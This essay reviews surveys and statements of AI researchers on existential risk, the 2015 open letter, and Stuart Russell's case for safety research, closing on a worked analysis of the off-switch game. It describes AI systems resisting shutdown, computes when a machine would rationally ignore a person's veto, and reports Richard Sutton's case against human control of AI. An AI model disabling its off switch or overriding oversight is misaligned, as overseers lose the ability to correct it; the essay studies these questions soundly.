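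The survey does not show that the people who ignored the email would have agreed. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. If fewer than about 49 percent of non-respondents would have done so, the median for everyone contacted would fall below 5 percent, and a nine-point gap between respondents and non-respondents is plausible. But even if non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give it at least a 5 percent chance, a third of all the researchers contacted would still have done so. Grace and colleagues have shown that this view is common in the field, though perhaps not that it is typical.

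### "What worries you most?"

Other surveys suggest less concern. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, in which the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. In 2022 another team asked computational linguistics researchers whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36 percent said yes.

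The strongest contrast comes from University College London. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name in their own words the one thing that most worried them about AI, and only 3 percent named existential risk. The team had emailed 99,516 people with recent AI papers in an online repository in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Of the respondents, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

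O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories, placing each answer in up to three. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and job loss (7.1 percent). With so many categories, no worry was likely to get a large share, so the 3.4 percent for existential risk is better compared with the 10.6 percent for malicious use than with 100 percent.

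The figure for existential risk was also smaller because related concerns had their own categories: "alignment and control" (4.0 percent), advanced AI such as superintelligence (2.0 percent), general fears about safety (1.6 percent) and the disempowerment of humans (1.0 percent). Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12 percent, and probably less because some answers counted more than once. Nearly nine in ten researchers were therefore most worried about something else. O'Donovan and colleagues are right that public debate gives extinction more prominence than most researchers do.

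The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues say that Grace treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking them for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain their views are. This is only partly fair, because Grace's published results show a very wide spread of answers and she has never presented her respondents as reliable forecasters. Grace says that the London survey had a response rate of 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for hers. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, but they count every survey that somebody started. The 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4 percent of the people they invited, and they offered no payment.

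Better methods would probably not remove the contrast, because the two teams asked different things. Grace's team asked how likely disaster is, and even people who rarely think about the subject will answer that with a number. O'Donovan's team asked what worries people most, and they are much more likely to pick a harm that is already happening than one that may never come. The hypothetical researcher could truthfully tell Grace's team that there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and tell O'Donovan's team that fake videos worry her most.

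The London survey therefore does not show that 97 percent of researchers dismiss existential risk, nor do the AI Impacts surveys show that most researchers are very worried about it. The answers agree where the two sets of questions are most similar. In 2023 Grace's team asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, and 86 percent of respondents said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh in the team's ranking.

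O'Donovan and colleagues go further than their data when they recommend that researchers and policymakers work on risks already of clear public concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Knowing what worries people most doesn't show where more money or effort would do the most good, because society may already be spending a lot on the biggest worry and almost nothing on the tenth biggest. O'Donovan and colleagues did ask about public funding for areas such as healthcare and the military, but Grace's question about priorities gives more direct evidence on safety research.

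Another survey they describe addresses more directly whether researchers are both hopeful and worried about AI. Luye Bao and two colleagues questioned 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits. About 21 percent were simply positive, and fewer than 10 percent were sceptical. Bao's team did not ask for probabilities of extinction, so the main objections to Grace's questions don't apply to this result.

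The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the scientific society that Dietterich and Horvitz had led, has also surveyed AI researchers. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76 percent of the 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Sceptics about the danger can take some comfort from this forecast, as Ng did from the weakness of translation software, but it covers only one method. A researcher who expects the breakthrough to come from another could be just as worried.

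In the same survey, 77 percent put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of general intelligence. This is weaker support for caution than it may seem, because hardly anyone would openly prefer a system with an unacceptable balance, and the answer doesn't show which risks the respondents had in mind. The result is consistent with wanting more safety research but adds little evidence that respondents want it.

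### Tools, agents and unfamiliar terms

None of these surveys explains why researchers disagree. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated this by asking 111 people about their beliefs and how well they knew the ideas behind AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had published at NeurIPS, and about one in ten replied. Two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16 percent worked in industry, and 9 percent (about ten people) were safety researchers, most of whom came through a Cambridge fellowship programme that had also supported Field's study.

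Field took the survey's statements from objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews, and found that participants' responses fell into two clusters. Some participants saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals or drives of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that people might be unable to control, and expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control that nobody had given it. The first group generally wanted to build AI that outperforms humans sooner than the second did.

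Many people did not fit neatly into either cluster. Forty-three percent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, while 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. Holding both views is sensible for someone who thinks the public alarm is excessive but the research is worthwhile, which was roughly Selman's position in 2015. Only 17 percent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and on average the industry participants rejected this more firmly than the safety researchers did.

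Many participants knew little about the ideas safety researchers discuss. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The same was true of 58 percent for scalable oversight, ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors. For instrumental convergence, it was 63 percent. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Field exaggerates the gap in the abstract by writing that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and 37 percent knew at least a little about it.

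Field included some specialised machine learning terms for comparison. Forty-three percent of participants knew at most the name of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of how software learns from examples, and 41 percent knew at most the name of Markov random fields, a way of modelling variables that depend on their neighbours. So these experts knew safety concepts less well than technical ones of similar difficulty, but their unfamiliarity with a specialism outside their own was fairly ordinary.

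People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Among participants familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent thought that people can always just turn AI systems off, compared with 41 percent of the others. People who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of -0.23. Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but this correlation accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers.

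Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from not knowing the research, and that better communication could help. That may be true, but the correlation would look the same if people who find the danger plausible read about it and learn the terms, while those who find it silly stop after the first article. Similarly, people who can explain what a rising sign is are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, but this does not suggest that studying astrology would persuade sceptics.

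A third factor could produce both the knowledge and the concern. Someone who expects AI to surpass humans within ten years has reason both to worry and to read about AI safety, unlike someone who thinks it is centuries away. A person's job matters too. Only about 25 participants knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and the ten or so safety researchers could make up a good part of that group. They also rejected the idea of simply turning AI off more firmly than anyone else. In that case, some of the difference between 15 and 41 percent would come from how Field recruited the sample.

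Field ran a small experiment that bears on whether unfamiliarity with the arguments causes low concern. Participants each read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the same statements before and after. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt by Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Participants liked Russell's text best, and concern rose slightly, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for low concern, reading an argument by a leading researcher ought to have had some effect. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

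## The 2015 open letter and the first lists of names

An open letter shows who holds an opinion, which surveys don't, but it can't measure how common the opinion is because nobody knows how many people read the letter and declined to sign. The best-known early example on AI safety is the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Yann LeCun, Oren Etzioni and Eric Horvitz, who had a reputation for playing down the danger.

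### From Asilomar to Puerto Rico

The letter originated in a study by a panel whose members saw little reason for alarm. Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up the panel in 2008 to study AI's long-term future and chaired it with Bart Selman. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Etzioni and Andrew Ng. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering.

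Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel shared a "deep enthusiasm and optimism" about AI. Most members doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or a large-scale loss of control. One subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Yet the members also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to minimize unexpected outcomes. They were in no hurry, because AI scientists at the time openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

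Six years later many researchers felt differently. In his 2015 slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman said the main reason was that machine perception was finally starting to work after more than 50 years. Programmers had long had methods for planning and reasoning, but their robots could hardly see or hear. Now they could connect those methods to perception. He said researchers had reached no consensus on how to respond. He expected the underlying technology to be difficult to restrict, because self-driving cars and autonomous weapons need much of the same technology, and he thought it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems.

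He presented the slides at a meeting that the Future of Life Institute held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Horvitz, Russell, Selman and the three founders of DeepMind helped organise it, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The organisers invited no journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. About 70 researchers discussed jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI, and spent one three-hour session on the intelligence explosion. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Etzioni do not appear among the participants' biographies in the institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), so they apparently signed a text that others had worked out.

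The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge announced in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that more than 70 people had signed by 11 January. The total later passed 8,000, and the institute's page now shows 11,251.

Within days, Elon Musk, who had spoken at the meeting and signed the letter, gave the institute $10 million for research grants. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in the announcement, which Siegel (2015) reproduced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. Open Philanthropy recommended another $1,186,000. By July the institute had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. Writing for the institute in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, Kumar (2015) said the researchers' agreement had moved Musk to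 donate. That agreement may have helped, but Musk was already publicly worried about AI and needed little persuading.

### The text of the letter

The letter begins with AI's recent successes, such as speech recognition, translation and self-driving vehicles, which had become commercially valuable enough that even small improvements attracted more investment. The signatories wrote that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might achieve with AI's help, and an end to disease and poverty is conceivable. They concluded that because AI has such potential, researchers should study how to "reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls". The letter does not use the words "danger", "risk", "safety" or "superintelligence".

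The letter's argument therefore depends on optimism about AI, much as Russell's own case for safety research does. It also relies on the unstated assumption that a technology powerful enough to end poverty could do great damage if it did the wrong thing. The letter gives no estimate of how likely that is. A sceptic such as Ng could accept all the letter's claims about AI's benefits and reply that research on the pitfalls could wait. The signatories, however, called the research timely and said that people could start on it "today".

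Many journalists nevertheless reported the letter as a warning. Littman (2015), in an essay for Live Science, quoted the headline "Top Scientists Have an Ominous Warning About Artificial Intelligence". The physicist Max Tegmark, the institute's president, complained on the discussion site Edge that many journalists seemed unable to write about AI without a picture of an armed robot. Viktoriya Krakovna told Popular Science that she and her colleagues wanted to present AI researchers as responsible people. The magazine sided with them against the alarming headlines, but after Musk's gift it added a note admitting it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. The headlines misdescribed the letter, but they were closer to what some of its organisers believed.

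### Three problems from the research agenda

The letter came with a longer document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published as the article *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They rejected the label "anti-AI", which some people had given it. Its short-term half includes unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and who pays when a self-driving car crashes. The technical problems are closer to what people now call alignment.

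A system can meet its requirements perfectly and still behave badly. Engineers can sometimes prove that if a system's surroundings satisfy certain assumptions, its behaviour will satisfy certain requirements. But the assumptions may be false, or the requirements may be the wrong ones. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when its designer should have asked for a clean floor. If the robot can empty its own container, its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again repeatedly. In a room with 100 grams of dirt, ordinary cleaning collects 100 grams, while nine rounds of dumping and recollecting bring the total to 1,000.

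Another problem, now called instrumental convergence, is that a capable system would have reason to stop people from switching it off or giving it a different task, since either would keep it from finishing its current one. Russell and colleagues wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which do not try to prevent such changes. They suggested designing the system's goals or how it makes decisions so that it has no reason to interfere.

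It is also very hard to write down what people value. Nobody could turn even a body of law into a numerical goal for a machine, and a literal version would work badly, because lawmakers rely on people to apply the law sensibly. A system might instead infer what people want by watching what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The agenda cites a 2000 paper in which Ng and Russell developed algorithms for this, and a 1994 article in which Etzioni and Daniel Weld argued that society would reject autonomous software without "some credible means of making them safe". Ng and Etzioni, two of the best-known sceptics of 2015, had therefore contributed to the research that the letter recommended.

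Russell and colleagues compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down. They said a "non-negligible" chance of building AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks was enough to justify starting early. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

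The insurance comparison is persuasive about small probabilities, but it leaves out the chance that the research fails. An insurer pays after any fire, while research helps only if it finds something useful in time. If there were a 1 percent chance of disaster and a 1 percent chance that the research would prevent it, the overall chance of averting a disaster would be 1 in 10,000. Even that could be a bargain at $7 million. But in 2015 Ng thought the chance that early research would help was close to zero, and the comparison does not address that objection.

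### What the signatories agreed to

The signatories ranged from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was devoted to the dangers of superintelligence, to Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. The Future of Life Institute's selection of prominent signatories also includes the presidents of two international AI societies and the two computer scientists who wrote the standard textbook, but not Ng or Littman.

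The signatories endorsed one recommendation, "expanded research" to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and agreed that this work was important and could begin at once. The letter explains "robust and beneficial" as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which few engineers would dispute. The signatories did not say when they expected human-level AI, how likely a catastrophe was or how much money the research deserved, and they did not ask for any limit on AI development. LeCun and Yudkowsky could therefore sign the same letter even if one was thinking of self-driving cars and the other of human extinction.

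The charity evaluator GiveWell noticed this ambiguity within months. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), its staff were unsure whether the signatories meant to endorse research on losing control of advanced AI, which was only one of many items in the agenda. They argued that there was reason to prepare either way, because either experts took the problem seriously or the people best placed to examine it were signing statements about it without thinking it through.

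This argument is better than it looks, even though it seems that no evidence could count against it. Expert endorsement would suggest the danger is more likely, while expert inattention would make outside work on it more valuable, so each gives a different reason to act. But GiveWell did not address a third possibility. Some signatories may have considered loss of control, judged it remote, and seen no need to say so in public because the rest of the agenda was sensible. Selman's remarks to Popular Science fit that description fairly well.

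### Scott Alexander's list

The blogger Scott Alexander wanted clearer statements than a signature. For his Slate Star Codex post of May 2015, he considered only full professors at good universities who had many highly cited papers, and respected scientists at large companies. They had to work on AI and to have argued firmly, more than once, that superintelligence could bring "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk". The singularity is a supposed point at which machines overtake people and start improving themselves, and change then becomes very fast. He named ten researchers, in addition to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who were dead.

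| Researcher | What he expected, in the passages Alexander used | What he wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Huge risks and huge benefits if AI succeeds | Control and safety at the centre of the field |
| David McAllester | Machines that design better machines, an "incredibly dangerous scenario" | Thought about "friendly AI", with early, safe systems as a test bed |
| Shane Legg | Human-level AI in the mid-2020s, and later something close to "absolute power" | Careful preparation |
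| Steve Omohundro | Advanced systems with potentially dangerous drives | A science of designing their goals |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | An intelligence explosion within decades, if trends continue | A good starting goal for self-improving systems |
| Murray Shanahan | A threat to humanity's existence and a great opportunity | Attention to both possibilities |
| Andrew Davison | Perhaps superhuman AI within 20 to 30 years | Wide public discussion |
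| Marcus Hutter | A virtual society of competing intelligent agents | Theoretical study |
| Hans Moravec | Robots that surpass people by 2050 | Acceptance of them as heirs |
| Richard Sutton | AIs that people do not control | Institutions for sharing power with them |

Russell, McAllester, Legg and Omohundro clearly wanted work on making advanced AI safe, and Schmidhuber came close to that position. It is less clear that the others shared it. Moravec, a robotics pioneer, thought machines would end human dominance and welcomed this. He met Alexander's criteria only because of their "and/or" wording, which includes anyone who expects superhuman machines soon, whether or not he fears them. Some of the evidence is also weak, since the entries for Moravec and Shanahan rely on Amazon's descriptions of their books, and Shanahan's had not yet been published.

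Sutton is the oddest inclusion. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, and he had spoken at the Puerto Rico meeting. Alexander quoted him as predicting that AIs "will not be under our control". His slides, *Creating Human-level AI*, contain the milder prediction that they "will not all be under our control". But he also compared controlling intelligent machines to slavery, told the meeting that "many here are trying to make slavery work", and warned that superintelligent slaves would become superintelligent adversaries. He advised people to lose their "sense of entitlement" and include AIs in their circle of empathy. He saw the danger in trying to control AIs, and much of the safety research in the letter's agenda was meant to make that control possible.

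Alexander's larger claim was that "believers" and "skeptics" wanted nearly the same thing. He argued that the two sides did not disagree much about when human-level AI would arrive. In a survey he cited, AI researchers gave it an even chance of arriving by 2040, while Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, two leading believers, expected it later. He thought their main disagreement was over when to start preparing.

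His strongest evidence came from the supposed sceptics. Horvitz had said that expecting one of his virtual receptionists to take over the world was like expecting a kite to turn into a 747 by itself. Yet he told National Public Radio that the stakes were high enough to justify "investing time and effort to be proactive", even if the chance was small. LeCun called an AI uprising "very unlikely and very far in the future", but still wanted precautionary measures and guidelines like those that bioethics panels drew up before genetic engineering became common.

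Horvitz supports Alexander's claim very well and LeCun supports it fairly well, although guidelines from an ethics panel fall well short of a technical research programme. The claim fails at both ends of the range of views, since Ng thought it was too early for anyone to do useful work, and neither Moravec nor Sutton wanted help keeping machines under control. Alexander admitted there was serious disagreement about whether AI might improve so suddenly that people would have to finish preparing beforehand. He also saw less evidence than he would have liked that most AI researchers understood that possibility.

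### How far apart they are now

The 2015 agreement depended on the belief that there was plenty of time. LeCun said, "as Yoshua wrote, we have quite a bit of time". Even people who expected rapid progress underestimated it. Sutton's slides projected that a computer would become world champion at the board game Go in 2025, but DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Legg had more accurately forecast a boom around 2020, followed by a decade of rapid progress, with risks becoming practically important once AI reached human level in the mid-2020s.

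Bengio no longer talks of having time, and CBS News titled its report *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quoted Hinton's warning that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". His warning uses the 2015 agenda's reasoning about intermediate goals but leads to a much worse outcome. Paul Christiano, who signed the letter as a graduate student, spoke alongside Hinton in Toronto in November. The journalist Shivaune Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, described their lectures as a "three-year alarm bell". LeCun still thinks such fears are overblown.

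Sutton's views have changed less than the debate around him. In September 2025 he called public fear of AI exaggerated and said that power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). His talk abstract, *The future of AI*, rejects "centralized control based on fear/safety" and urges people to embrace AI as the next big step in the universe's development. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that he was setting out to build such systems himself. His 2015 slides already showed that he would be a poor ally for people who wanted control.

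The organisers have changed their position too. In 2015 Alexander wrote that anyone who demanded bans on AI research was an idiot, and that the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed. Since September 2025 the Future of Life Institute has been collecting signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The page shows 134,015 signatures. A ban on superintelligence would leave most AI research legal, but it goes far beyond what Alexander thought both sides wanted, which was for a few bright people to work on the problem.

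### Who chose the names

Alexander's list refuted the claim that genuine AI researchers do not worry about superintelligence, because a few who do are enough to disprove it. But the list cannot show how many others agree with them, as Katja Grace pointed out about collections of quotations in general.

Ten names reveal little about how common deep worry about AI was among researchers. Grace's first survey went to about 1,700 people from only two conferences, and 355 of them answered its question about how good or bad advanced AI would be. If just 3 percent of the 1,700 had been deeply worried, Alexander could have quoted about 50 people, enough for five lists as long as his. His ten names count for more than ten ordinary researchers would, because fewer researchers are eminent, but nobody knows how many eminent researchers there were.

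The 2009 panel offers a rough check on Alexander's list, because its members were eminent and it was not a gathering of people worried about AI. Of the 25 members, only McAllester is on the list. Ramez Naam, whose post Alexander was answering, had quoted Etzioni and Ng on the other side, and Alexander added Horvitz as a sceptic who was less sceptical than his reputation suggested. Together, the two posts covered the views of four panel members. The other 21 may have agreed with either side or had no strong opinion.

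Alexander openly called his post "kind of a counter-list" to Naam's, which he accused of cherry-picking, and invited readers to suggest important people he had forgotten. He also thanked people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute for help and suggestions. Within days Krakovna recommended the post on the institute's website as a "comprehensive review" of prominent researchers' opinions. The organisation behind the letter had thus helped with the list and then publicised it as independent support. Nothing suggests that anyone misquoted a researcher on purpose, but people who set out to find concerned researchers will mostly list concerned ones.

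A reader of the post raised a different selection effect. He argued that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, just as people who hope for life on Mars are more likely to become astrophysicists. Alexander replied that if critics dismissed AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, they would have nobody left to trust. Another reader answered, correctly, that both complaints could be true. The Mars comparison works better for the belief that AI will succeed than for the belief that it is dangerous, since fear of a technology is an unlikely reason to spend a career building it.

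Someone compiling the opposite list could have taken most of it from the letter's signatories, such as LeCun, Etzioni, Horvitz and Selman. The list could also have included Littman, who wrote less than three weeks after the letter appeared that the day when machines take over the planet "will likely never arrive".

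## Stuart Russell's argument from AI's success

Stuart Russell drafted the 2015 letter and was the first to sign it, but his own case for safety research goes much further. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig of Google. The first edition, from the mid-1990s, had a section called "What if we do succeed?" In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said that people in AI hadn't seemed to think about that question much, probably because success was too far away.

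On his website, in a passage that Slate Star Codex quoted, Russell argues that AI is likely to succeed and that unconstrained success "brings huge risks and huge benefits". He then asks what people can do now to improve their chances of getting the benefits and avoiding the risks. This argument will persuade only people who believe in AI, since anyone who expects the field to fail can reject his first claim.

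### Why he expects success

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defended the first step of his argument by pointing to the money and talent entering the field and the absence of any fundamental obstacle. He asked what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. That shows only that superhuman AI is possible, so the claim that it is likely rests on the money and talent. He gave no date, but quoted AI pioneer John McCarthy's 1977 guess of between five and 500 years.

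Russell was not especially good at predicting how AI would succeed. In 2022 he thought it was too optimistic to expect more data and computing power to be enough. He called language models' understanding "brittle and often parrot-like" and expected the field to move back towards systems built on logic and probability within a decade. Four years later, language models have advanced much further than he expected.

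He also noted that these programs processed thousands of times more text than any human has ever read and still understood it poorly. Ng had said almost the same about translation software in 2015 and concluded that nobody could usefully work on the dangers yet, whereas Russell concluded that people should prepare because the missing breakthroughs might come at any time. Later advances undermined Ng's position but not Russell's, because Russell's argument never relied on slow progress.

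### The value of success

To estimate the benefits, Russell imagined giving everyone on Earth the living standard of an American at the 88th percentile. World output would have to rise about tenfold, from $76 trillion a year to about $750 trillion. The last tenfold rise in output per person took from 1820 to 2010. With future income discounted at 5 percent, an extra $674 trillion every year is worth about $13.5 quadrillion today ($674 trillion ÷ 0.05). If the change took 20 years to phase in, the figure would still be $6.8 quadrillion. The increase would require no new inventions, because general-purpose AI could apply existing technology far more widely and effectively.

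Russell admitted that the estimate leaves out politics, and that companies or countries might hoard the gains. Its main purpose is to show why AI development is so hard to stop. In his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he argued that without potential benefits, nobody would build the technology and there would be no danger. He added that if people fail to reduce the risks, there will be no benefits either. After the Chernobyl disaster, for example, several countries gave up nuclear power, and between 1991 and 2010 the world added only about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity per year as it had just before the accident.

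Russell's figures can also be used to estimate the cost of a delay. At a 5 percent discount rate, benefits received a year later are worth about 5 percent less. A year's delay would therefore be worthwhile if it raised the chance of getting them from 80 percent to more than 84 percent. This assumes that failure would only mean going without the benefits. If it meant extinction, a much smaller increase would be enough.

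### The fault in the "standard model"

Russell's explanation of the risk starts with how researchers have usually defined AI. Under what he calls the standard model, people choose an objective, such as winning at chess or reaching the airport, and the machine works out how to achieve it. This was fairly safe in the laboratory, since a robot that can only drive around a building cannot do much harm.

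Outside the laboratory a machine has more options, and an objective that leaves something out can do real harm, as in Wiener's bottle factory. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king whose touch turned even his food to gold. In Russell's hypothetical example, a household robot cooks the cat because the children are hungry, the fridge is empty, and nobody has told it how much the owners value the cat. Making the robot a better cook would not help, because it would still be pursuing the wrong objective.

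In his slides *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell warned that the best plan for achieving an incomplete objective often pushes whatever people left out to an extreme value. For example, a car whose only objective is to reach the airport as quickly as possible would sacrifice any amount of comfort or pedestrian safety to save one second, because neither counts in its calculations.

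His real examples are less dramatic. In 2019 he blamed social media algorithms for getting more clicks by manipulating what people want, "with disastrous consequences for democratic systems". The mechanism is plausible, but it is hard to establish how much it has harmed democracy. In Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he gives the newer example of companies training chatbots to please users, who may then be told what they want to hear even when it is false. This fits his diagnosis better, since a user's approval is easy to measure but only a rough substitute for what is good for the user.

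### Fusion and the chain reaction

Russell thinks the people who build AI should do the safety work themselves. On his website, he compares them with nuclear fusion researchers, who treat containing the reaction as one of the main problems of their field. He writes in his slides that this "isn't 'Ethics of AI', it's common sense."

Russell's comparison of AI safety to fusion containment is right about who should do the work, but the incentives differ. To become a commercial prospect, controlled fusion must achieve both containment and a sustained reaction that breaks even on energy, according to an article in the science review Inference. A fusion researcher who neglects containment therefore has nothing to sell, whereas an AI company can sell a badly aligned system that is useful most of the time. Ordinary nuclear reactors, which Russell uses as a comparison elsewhere, are a closer match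 because they can produce cheap electricity for years before a dangerous fault becomes apparent.

Russell saw a commercial motive for alignment. He told Quanta Magazine that one or two roasted cats would be enough to stop people buying household robots. That motive works best for faults that customers notice, but some recent evidence suggests it can also work before a product reaches them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the company called off a major release when the model failed tests of alignment, including honesty. Russell's comment in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* was "I think it's about time".

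Russell's other favourite comparison is with Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the prospect of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. Russell is right that an eminent expert's dismissal is poor protection against a breakthrough. But physicists did not run a reactor until 1942, so even this famously sudden advance took nine years to get from idea to machine.

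One mistake also doesn't show which way experts usually err. Russell's 2022 essay quotes Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who were far too hopeful when they predicted in 1957 that machines would handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future". The two cases support uncertainty about dates, which is enough for Russell's purposes, since he said in his slides that few AI researchers believed superintelligence was imminent.

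The nuclear story also partly supports Ng's view. In 1932, a physicist could hardly have begun work on making reactors safe, because nobody knew how a reactor would work. Russell has a good answer, based on the standard model of AI. If the danger comes from pursuing a badly stated objective, researchers can study it before they know which technology will make the pursuit effective.

He also argued that when to start depends on how long the preparation will take. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to prepare. In his slides, aliens email humanity to announce that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and they receive an out-of-office reply.

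### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell's remedy is to make a machine's objective whatever people actually want. The machine should start out uncertain what that is and learn about it from their behaviour. For example, a household robot that watches its owner get out of bed, make coffee and then look happy should infer that coffee matters to the owner in the morning. Books and films supply much more evidence, including, as Russell put it, "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why".

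Russell's "assistance games" build on the inverse reinforcement learning that he and Ng worked on, in which the machine only watches the person. In an assistance game, the person knows the machine is there and can teach it, give it orders or tell it to stop.

A machine that is uncertain about what people want may have reason to ask before acting, but only if it can learn more. Otherwise, it would average over the possibilities and pursue the average like any other fixed objective.

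### The off-switch game

The best-known result in this programme is about whether a machine would let someone switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this, since, in Russell's phrase, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines when that reason disappears.

In the game, a machine has thought of something to do for a person but isn't sure she would like it. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the machine off. The machine chooses the option with the highest expected value for her.

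Suppose the action is worth 10 to her with probability 0.8 and -20 with probability 0.2, and that she knows which. The options are worth:

- Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (-20) = 4
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for her decision: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is best because her veto replaces a loss of 20 with zero one time in five, which makes waiting worth 4 more on average than acting at once. The machine needs no special rule about obedience, because it can infer from being switched off that the action would have been bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

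People make mistakes, however. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, she sometimes blocks a good action and sometimes allows a bad one. Waiting is then worth:

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20) = 8 − 12*e*

If she errs 10 percent of the time, waiting for her decision is worth 6.8, compared with 4 for ignoring her. The two options are equal at an error rate of one third, and the machine does better to ignore her at any higher rate. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 2, because her decision would carry no more information than a random power cut.

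The one-third limit depends on how confident the machine is. The table keeps the same payoffs of 10 and -20.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Highest error rate at which waiting is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
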